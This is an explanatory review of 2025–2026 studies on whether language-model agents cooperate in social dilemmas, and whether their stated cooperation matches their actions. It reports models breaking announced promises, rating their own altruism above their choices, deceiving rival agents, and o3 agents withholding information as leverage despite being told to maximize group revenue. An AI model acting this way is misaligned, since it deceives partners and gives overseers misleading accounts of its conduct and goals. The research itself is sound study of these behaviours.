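Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they outperform earlier models in mathematics and planning. Two papers from 2025 reported that these models also contribute less to the groups they play in. If that holds in general, groups of agents could do worse as their members become more capable.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether language models show the same pattern as people in a 2012 study, where those who decided faster were more likely to contribute to a public good. The paper takes most of its title from that study. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the human result.

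### The evidence from 2025

Their public goods game again has four players and a pool that doubles, but each player has 100 points, contributes all or none of them, and plays only one round. The prompt gives the model no goal and describes it as uncertain which strategies are preferable and whether the players will interact again.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out its reasoning first, the rate dropped steeply with five or six reasoning steps and was 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%, although that request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

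Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, 100 times per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives 200. Each arrow points from the model without extended reasoning to the model with it.

| Pair | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
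| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every entry falls, but by very different amounts. Only the last row compares a model with itself, and that model's cooperation barely changed in the two games where giving increases the total. The other rows compare separate models from the same company, which may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can play selfishly without extended reasoning.

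The models could also give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from somebody else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59% of the time. Gemini also punished less with reasoning, but DeepSeek and Claude punished more, so reasoning had no consistent effect on how willing models were to give up points to enforce a norm.

Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds and compared the groups' earnings. They report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures appear to be gains over what a group would have had if its members had kept all their points, because a group that always contributed in full would gain exactly 4,000. If so, the full totals were 7,932 and 4,740, and the o1 groups ended up about 40% poorer, compared with the 81% difference between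 the reported figures.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it kept its own points and received a share of theirs. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Over the ten rounds, GPT-4o contributed less when it played with o1, while o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, contributions began at about 58% and ended below 50%.

#### A game with punishment

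Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a longer game in which agents could enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two institutions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the institution's members shared it equally. In one of the institutions, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three. Each agent received another 20 tokens for this stage, so it ended the round with 52 if everyone contributed in full and 40 if nobody did.

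| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
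| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the other four models. Payoffs separate the two groups less clearly, since GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, earned slightly less than three of the five reasoning entries.

The three o3-mini rows show the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Its contributions rose with effort, but its payoff fell to less than the 40 tokens that each agent would have had if nobody had ever contributed. Punishment explains the drop, because each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total and a reward only moves a token between agents, while a punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. At high effort, contributions alone would have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent, so punishment must have destroyed about 10.6 of them, compared with 1.9 at low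 effort. The high-effort result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but it doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning leads an agent to give less.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four types of behaviour. The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative over time. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions declined until they collapsed, o3-mini at low and medium effort stuck to fixed amounts, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between cooperating and not cooperating.

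The researchers then had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. The increasingly cooperative models cited fostering cooperation 63 percentage points more often than the declining type. The declining type more often cited Nash equilibrium, by 32 points, and living off others' contributions, by 28 points. But o1-mini was the main example of the declining type, so this contrast may mostly reflect how one model writes. The written reasons may also justify a choice without having caused it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gives a similar caution about its own analysis of agents' private notes.

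All the models in this game had to give reasons for their choices, and they were prompted to "reason deeply" when choosing an institution. The experiment therefore compares models trained for long reasoning with models that reasoned more briefly.

### From a calculation to a choice

Both papers suggest that reasoning models work out the selfish answer and then act on it. In the four-player public goods game, a model that checks each case finds that keeping its points leaves it with 50 more than contributing them, whatever the others do. If all four players keep their points, each ends with 100, but each would have had 200 if all four had contributed.

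The arithmetic is correct, but each contribution also adds 100 points to the group's total, so the right choice depends on the goal, which Li and Shirado left to the model. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote a five-step plan that ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. Longer reasoning may have lowered contributions because it gave the model more chances to treat the question as a textbook exercise, in which players usually care only about themselves.

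Li and Shirado suggest a different possible explanation. Training on human feedback may teach models to give generous answers, while reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive outlook from earlier work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed so little when its extended thinking was on.

The calculation can also favour cooperation. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives loses 100 points. Suppose the partner has a chance *s* of making the same choice because it reasons the same way, and otherwise chooses independently. Giving then brings back 200*s* points on average, so even a selfish player should give when *s* is above 50%.

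*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which Gemini models were told how similar the two players were. By the calculation for that game, too, defecting is the better choice below 50% similarity and cooperating is better above it. The researchers ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort and found the same overall pattern at each. At low effort, Gemini shifted gradually from defecting to cooperating as similarity rose, while at high effort it switched sharply at 50%.

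More reasoning brought Gemini's choices closer to the calculation, so the model cooperated more in some cases and less in others. Cooperation above 50% isn't a sacrifice, though, because the agent expects to gain from it.

### Changing the reasoning and keeping the model

The cleanest test of the 2025 claim is to vary how much a model reasons and hold everything else constant. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, includes two such comparisons. The comparisons cover ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, played over repeated rounds with the same partners.

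| Model | Cooperation, thinking off | Cooperation, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |

Both differences are within the margin of error. Thinking improved the models' scores in games that require a player to reason several steps ahead, but it had little effect on how often they cooperated. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 31.0%, whereas Li and Shirado found that V3 cooperated more often.

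The averages don't show a small change that is consistent with the 2025 claim. After a partner had defected, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 11.1% of the time without thinking and 6.6% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. Thinking may have reduced some of the riskier giving, since cooperating with a partner who has just defected is more likely to end in a loss.

Affonso's test can't rule out a larger effect of reasoning in one-shot games, because when agents will meet again, a selfish agent that thinks ahead may cooperate to keep its partner cooperating. The standard versions of the models also wrote visible text while deciding, so they may have reasoned even with "thinking off".

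#### The content of the reasoning

Cooperation may depend on what a model reasons about as well as how long it reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and told them to aim for long-term reward. As in COOPSHIFT, cooperation often fell when agents could see more earlier rounds, here in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two earlier rounds and in 20.6% when it could see eighty. Cooperation often fell less when the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning.

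That result supports the 2025 claim, but a second experiment complicates it. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds, all from the public goods game. With eighty rounds visible, the trained model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final action, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Either way, the model still wrote out its reasoning, and cooperation no longer collapsed. However, an agent that cooperates for the sake of later rounds expects to recover what it gives up, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would accept a lasting loss.

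Reasoning can also help a group carry out a plan that involves losses, as it did in Rehm's smallest lake, where the groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members. Their success doesn't show that the agents became more willing to give up their own places.

### Current models disagree with one another

Newer models do not always show the sharp drop seen in 2025. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three successors they class as reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Claude's cooperation rate was 56.8% for the older version and 56.7% for the newer one, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 42.9% to 54.4%.

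The newer models adjusted strongly to their partner, cooperating in 91.2% of rounds with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one. The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for both the player and the pair, so failing to cooperate is a mistake. The newer models always cooperated in this game, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time.

The last round tests sacrifice, but most of the others don't, because cooperating in them can earn a player more points later. If both players cooperate, each gets 5 points. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. A player who cooperates in the last round with a partner who also cooperates therefore gives up 2 points so that the partner gets 3 more, and has no later round in which to recover the loss.

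With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the partner's face showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both had cooperated. All three are reasoning models, so the ability to reason can't explain why Claude accepted a loss in the last round and GPT-5.2 didn't.

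Affonso found a similar split in the last of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54% in round nine to zero. GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning, dropped almost as sharply, from 47% to 1.5%. Across the study, a model's developer predicted cooperation better than whether it was a reasoning model. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3.

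But comparing model generations can't isolate the effect of reasoning. de Melo and colleagues point out that their newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training, and they call for tests that vary the reasoning budget of a single model. They also asked the newer models to explain every choice, while the older models mostly answered without explanations. The labels are inconsistent too, since Affonso lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as running without thinking, while de Melo and colleagues count it as a reasoning model.

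The goal stated in the prompt may matter more than any of these differences. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot public goods games, but it reached the group optimum in the simulated city of 225 agents, where the prompt mentioned the collective reward. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, did not reach the optimum under the same prompt, so mentioning the group's interest did not lead every reasoning model to adopt it as a goal.

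## Do agents cooperate as much as they say they do?

Asking a model whether it cooperates is quicker than watching it play hundreds of games, but the answer is useful only if it matches what the model does. An agent's stated cooperation is what it says about its values, intentions or promises, and its realized cooperation is the measured effect of its actions on the others in the task.

An agent can give a general description of itself ("I care about helping others"), promise the other players a particular action ("I will contribute 5 tokens"), or give a reason while it acts ("I want to repair trust"). A general description can be wrong even if no single action contradicts it. Anyone can check whether the agent kept a promise, because a promise names an action. A reason may predict the agent's next move poorly, or rest on a mistake about what the move does. A mismatch between an agent's words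 and actions doesn't necessarily come from selfishness, since agents told to maximize the group's result also sometimes fail to help.

### Calculating the gap

The simplest measure is the rate at which agents say they will cooperate minus the rate at which they do. Suppose three agents play ten rounds each, and before every round each agent announces whether it will give to the group or keep its points. The measure is then the share of the 30 announcements that promised to give minus the share of the 30 decisions in which the agent gave.

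| Agent | Rounds it promised to give | Rounds it gave | Gap | Rounds in which it broke its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | +30 points | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | −30 points | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Agent 1 promised to give in 90% of rounds and gave in 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Agent 2 gave more often than it promised, so its gap is negative. Together, the agents made 18 promises to give and gave 18 times, so the average gap is zero even though no agent reliably did what it said it would.

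If we ignore the signs, the average gap is 20 points, which reveals the errors of agents 1 and 2 but not agent 3's. Agent 3 promised to give in the first five rounds and gave in the last five instead. To detect that, a researcher has to compare each promise with the action that followed it. A general self-description can't be checked this way because it doesn't refer to any particular round.

### Self-descriptions

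*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models in three ways. One was an association test, in which the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest". They averaged 0.87, where 1 means that every positive word went under other-interest and every negative word under self-interest.

In the forced-choice test, each model answered 17 questions with two options each, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The models picked the option that benefited others 65.6% of the time on average, from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

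The models rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 15 statements about their own altruism. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100%, their average self-rating was 77.5%.

The association scores did not predict the choices. The correlation was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If there were no real link, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance 29% of the time (*p* = 0.29). This is unsurprising, because a model can get a high score from the meanings of the words alone. Self-ratings correlated with the choices at 0.36, which was not statistically significant either, though Andric cautions that 24 models are too few to detect a moderate link reliably.

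The average self-rating was 11.9 points above the average choice rate, and 75% of the models rated themselves more than 5 points too high. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Self-rating | Choices that benefited others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | +33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% | +30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% | +8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% | +2.1 |
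| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17.3 |

Llama's and Grok's errors went in opposite directions, so they offset each other in the average gap. Such offsetting has little effect, because 22 of the 24 models rated themselves as more cooperative than their choices were. The average gap is 11.9 points, and ignoring the signs raises it only to 13.7.

A bigger problem is that the self-rating and the choice rate measure different things. A model whose altruism score averages 6 out of 7 gets a self-rating of 83%, but that rating isn't a prediction that it will choose the generous option 83% of the time. The average gap between the two percentages is about 0.7 of a step on the seven-point scale. The margin for calling a model accurate, 5 percentage points, is also very narrow, since changing one of its 17 answers moves its choice rate by about 6 points.

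#### Is a forced choice behaviour?

In the forced-choice test, the models advised an imaginary friend. They had nothing to lose and nobody received anything, so a generous answer was not a sacrifice. In a game, the points aren't real money, but a player's choice determines its own score, which it has often been told to maximize, and affects the scores of others.

Some of the answers counted as selfish could be good advice. One question asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model may recommend waiting because the swimmer could drown too. In a pilot with a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. The final version omits it, so the test measures which extreme a model recommends when it can't give its usual answer.

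The comparison has some value because many of the self-rating statements are also about advice, such as how often the model encourages users to do small favours. A large gap like Grok 4 Fast's suggests that a model describes its own advice inaccurately, but we can learn little from it about what the model would give up as a member of a group.

#### When self-descriptions do predict

Better questions can make models' self-descriptions more informative. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, implicit bias and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with others). They asked the models some questions about broad personality traits and others about the specific task ahead.

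When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the task-specific answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, excluding implicit bias. That is about as high as in research on people. The personality answers predicted almost nothing, which may help explain why *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which relied on broad trait questionnaires, found little of the link between agreeableness and sycophancy that people show.

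When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the task-specific answers lost most of their predictive value for most models. For sycophancy, they lost nearly all of it. A model that can see its earlier answers may be acting to stay consistent with them, so a questionnaire from one conversation is weak evidence of how the model will act in another.

The average again combined opposite patterns from individual models. Across all four tasks, the correlation was +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the tasks tested cooperation. Asking specific questions also doesn't guarantee that the answers will predict behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the self-descriptions of 25 models poorly predicted their behavior, even in scenarios built from the statements in those self-descriptions.

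### Promises to other players

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* compares each agent's promise with its action. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six one-round games in groups of three to five. The games included the volunteer's dilemma, a public goods game and a fishing game in which the lake's fish population collapses if the group catches too much.

Each prompt told the model which action it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

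But the researchers had assigned these promises to the models, using every possible announcement in turn so that all the models would face the same situations. Three of the games have two possible actions and the other three have six. A player that ignored its assigned announcement would therefore contradict it half the time in the first set and five sixths of the time in the second, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. The average across models was lower, at 56.6%, so most models were more likely to take an action if it had been assigned as their announcement.

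#### Who gained from the broken promises?

The researchers classified each broken promise by its effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming the others did what they had announced. They used a separate measure of group welfare for each game, such as whether the lake survived. The table's third column averages their results over models, games and group sizes. The last column counts only situations where that kind of move was available.

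| Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Share of all decisions | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | No worse | 29% | 72.9% |
| Gains | Worse | 16% | 38.4% |
| Doesn't gain | Better | 3% | 27.7% |
| Doesn't gain | No better | 9% | 19.3% |

About four fifths of the broken promises benefited the model, but only a little over a quarter did so while harming the group. Many were harmless. In the weakest-link game, for example, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each player loses points for its own effort. A player that announced an effort of 5 when the others announced 2 can cut its effort to 2 and gain 6 points without affecting anyone else.

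The researchers also told the models to maximize their own payout, so the experiment shows that models given a selfish goal often pursue it despite what they announced. It can't show how models would treat promises without that goal.

The public goods game gives the clearest evidence on whether agents make the sacrifices they promise, because every token an agent contributes leaves it worse off. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 50% and 59% of them, depending on the group's size, and Qwen3-30B broke none. No model ever contributed more than it had announced. These results use each model's most common answer out of five.

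Qwen3-30B may follow through on its announcements more because it tends to repeat them than because it is loyal. In about 80% of its weakest-link decisions, it did what it had announced even though switching would have benefited it and hurt nobody.

#### Helping by breaking a promise

The researchers call the moves in the table's third row altruistic, but some of them involved no personal loss. In the fishing game, a model could make such a move only when the lake was about to collapse and leave everyone with zero. By catching nothing, the model saved the lake for the others and ended with zero, the same as it would have had if the lake had collapsed.

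Agents did make real sacrifices in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally. In a group of three, a diner who orders the cheap dish gives up 3 points and saves each of the others 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 always ordered the cheap dish in these groups, even after announcing the expensive one, so it sometimes cooperated more than it had said it would. In groups of five, however, it always ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one.

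#### Did the models show that they knew?

GPT-5.1 scored the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises on a scale of 1 to 5. A 1 meant the explanation did not mention the model's announcement, and a 4 meant it used a word such as "lie" or "betray". A 5 meant it included strategic reasoning, for instance that others might break their promises too. For most models, most explanations scored low.

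The researchers describe this as unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. There is little evidence for either interpretation because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. A model might also omit an announcement it never made from its reasoning because it considers the announcement irrelevant.

The researchers argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well, but an agent that writes its own promise can choose one it means to keep. Still, agents do sometimes act against their own declarations. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for resources and declared future attacks. They deceived one another even without permission to lie, and permission mainly added bluffs and diversions. The declarations still reduced the risk of extinction, so unreliable statements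 can be useful to a group.

An agent may also be unable to do what it promises. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises to send a reminder tomorrow but won't run again until the user sends another message.

### Reasons and messages during play

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own messages in a prisoner's dilemma. Players tried to keep their penalties low. In the standard version, each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and its partner got 10.

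The researchers gave two copies of a model a made-up result for a previous round. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both chose their next move. The table shows what happened after an agent apologised for defecting against a cooperative partner.

| Model | Apologising agent cooperated next | Its partner cooperated next |
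|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 nearly always did what they said they would, even though their partners often defected. The other common measure, whether both players cooperated, would have made these two models look less reliable than they were.

When agents in this position said they wanted to repair trust, both players cooperated next in about 74% of cases for Claude but 23% for Mistral. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologised (49% of the time) than if it didn't (94%).

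#### Paying and then defecting

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Doing so was a sacrifice within the game, although it left the players' combined total unchanged.

After defecting against a cooperative partner, Mistral paid in all 30 trials, GPT-5.5 in 29, Claude in 14 and Gemini in 8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini always cooperated after paying. Mistral cooperated after 60% of its payments and Claude after 36% (5 of 14). The samples are small, but Claude's and Mistral's results show that an agent can accept a loss in one step and defect in the next.

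#### Calling defection cooperation

Some mismatches came from agents mislabelling the moves. Option A was defection, and both players got higher penalties if both chose it than if both cooperated. Yet after one round of mutual cooperation, Claude wrote, "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round to reduce both our penalties."

Mistral made the same mistake consistently when compensation was available. In all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised, spoke of rebuilding trust and encouraged both players to choose option A, then chose option A itself. This move matched its recommendation but contradicted its talk of cooperation, so whether it kept its word depends on which part of the message a researcher scores. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether such messages reflected confusion, an attempt to persuade or a disconnect between writing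 a message and choosing a move.

#### How the measurement creates a gap

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared models' written reasoning for each poker move with the move they made, although poker players compete rather than cooperate. The study first used software to infer the intended move from the model's free-form reasoning. The inferred move differed from the actual one in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

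When the software instead read a labelled line in which the model stated its decision, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the original gap arose because the models often discussed several moves before choosing one, and the software picked the wrong move.

The models were less consistent in turning their reasoning into decisions. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimates and the rule for choosing a move. In 13.9% of decisions, it then announced a move that didn't follow from them, nearly always a more cautious one. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut that share to 6.8%.

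## What explains the gap between stated and realized cooperation?

An agent that says it will help its group may fail to do so for several reasons. It may be unable to carry out its plan. It may favor its own score, or try to beat its partners, even though nobody told it to. It may react to a detail in the wording of the task. Or its training may have taught it to describe itself as cooperative without making it act that way.

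Each explanation predicts that a different change would close the gap:

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The agent can't carry out its plan | Taking over the hard steps, or spelling them out |
| It favours its own score or rank | Paying it to help, or hiding its partners' scores |
| It reacts to the wording | Rephrasing the same task |
| It learned to describe itself separately from learning to act | Training its conduct directly, since a new self-description would change little |

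A model can have more than one of these problems. In a social dilemma they are hard to tell apart, because a selfish agent and a confused one may both keep their points.

### A task in which helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, an experiment presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, agents lose nothing by helping one another. Ten copies of a model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. An agent that submits a completed task earns $10,000 and receives a new task.

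On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent can also send a false value, which cuts the revenue from the recipient's task but doesn't affect the sender.

The prompt tells every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. The researchers compare this objective with a hypothetical selfish one, under which an agent cares only about revenue from its own tasks. Suppose an agent sends the last piece that a partner needs:

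| What the sender might care about | Effect of sending the piece |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole group | +$10,000 |
| Its own revenue | $0 |
| Its lead over that partner | −$10,000 |

An agent that follows its instructions always sends the piece. A selfish agent gains nothing directly by sending or withholding it, so selfishness alone doesn't predict withholding. But an agent has a reason to withhold the piece if it wants to finish ahead of its partners or hopes to trade the piece for something it needs.

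For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that asks every holder for what it needs, sends whatever others ask for and submits tasks at once. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, which the researchers treat as the maximum.

Eight models from 2025 each played five runs. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the maximum, while o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%. Output had almost no correlation (0.16) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a common measure of general capability, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

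### Automating one side of the exchange

A task fails if the agent never asks for a piece or doesn't submit once it has all four, so a low total doesn't show that agents refused to help. To separate these causes of failure, the researchers had software take over part of the exchange.

In one version, the software asked the listed holders for each missing piece every round, and the agents only had to answer and submit. If a group still did badly, poor requests couldn't be the reason. In the other version, the software truthfully answered every request, and the agents had to ask and submit. If a group did well in this version, its agents were able to ask and submit, so the trouble in normal play must have come from sending the pieces.

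The table shows tasks completed as a share of the maximum, along with the share of requests that agents answered truthfully in normal play. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% because it also sent pieces that nobody asked for.

| Model | Normal play | Requests answered | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
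| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 had nearly opposite weaknesses. Flash agents did well when software made their requests for them and badly when they had to ask for themselves, so they were willing to share but poor at getting what they needed. The o3 agents nearly reached the maximum when software answered requests for them, but their groups stalled whenever they depended on one another to send what was requested.

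Withholding reduces task completion more than it reduces response rates, because a task needs all four pieces. If each request has a 60% chance of an answer, all four pieces arrive 13% of the time, compared with 81% if the chance is 95%. These figures illustrate the effect but don't predict completion rates, since agents can ask again, and DeepSeek-R1 completed far more tasks than o3 despite answering a smaller share of requests.

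The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly failed to cooperate. The case is much weaker for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, whose groups completed far fewer tasks when software made their requests for them than when they made their own. Reluctance to share can't explain that drop, but the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents. Twenty open tasks need 80 pieces, and agents already hold about a tenth of those, so the software would make about 72 requests in the first round, or about seven per agent. Answering each request requires writing the exact name and value of the piece in a strict format. The totals don't distinguish agents that lose track of requests from agents that withhold pieces.

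When software did the asking, the agents also still had to submit their own tasks, and o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it held every piece, while o3-mini submitted 60.7%. Both submitted all such tasks when software did the answering. Some of the shortfall that the researchers attribute to withholding therefore came from tasks that agents could have submitted but didn't.

A test with 20 agents helps separate overload from reluctance, since an agent that struggles to keep track should do worse in a bigger group. DeepSeek-R1's share of the maximum roughly halved, to 20%, while o3's stayed at about 18%. Overload therefore seems to explain DeepSeek-R1's losses better than o3's.

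### Bargaining with nothing to sell

Agents wrote private notes each round, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

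The notes are consistent with the automation test for o3 but not for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained this language, even though the runs that supplied them averaged just 27 completed tasks, so its failures look more like mistakes than strategy.

Even o3 may have misunderstood the rules. One of its agents planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders keep their copies, but the prompt printed in the paper leaves this out. Its instruction to use the send action to "transfer" information could suggest that the sender loses it. An agent that believed this would expect to lose information by helping, though it could have corrected the belief by checking its own list after sending something.

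The researchers also call the trading language surprising in an environment with no market or financial framing. There was no market, but the prompt placed the agents in a company, mentioned revenue and showed a "Revenue Board" with every agent's earnings. A model could easily read that as a competition, despite the instruction to maximize the total.

### Protocols and bonuses

The researchers tried three remedies. The first added a short protocol to the prompt: request everything you need, send what others request and submit as soon as you can. The second paid a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of a maximum of 204.

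| Model | Normal play | Protocol | Bonus | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

They conclude that explicit protocols help models that lack competence, while small incentives help those that withhold cooperation. The results for o3 fit this well, since the bonus nearly tripled its output and helped much more than the protocol did. An agent already working for the group's revenue shouldn't need a bonus to cooperate.

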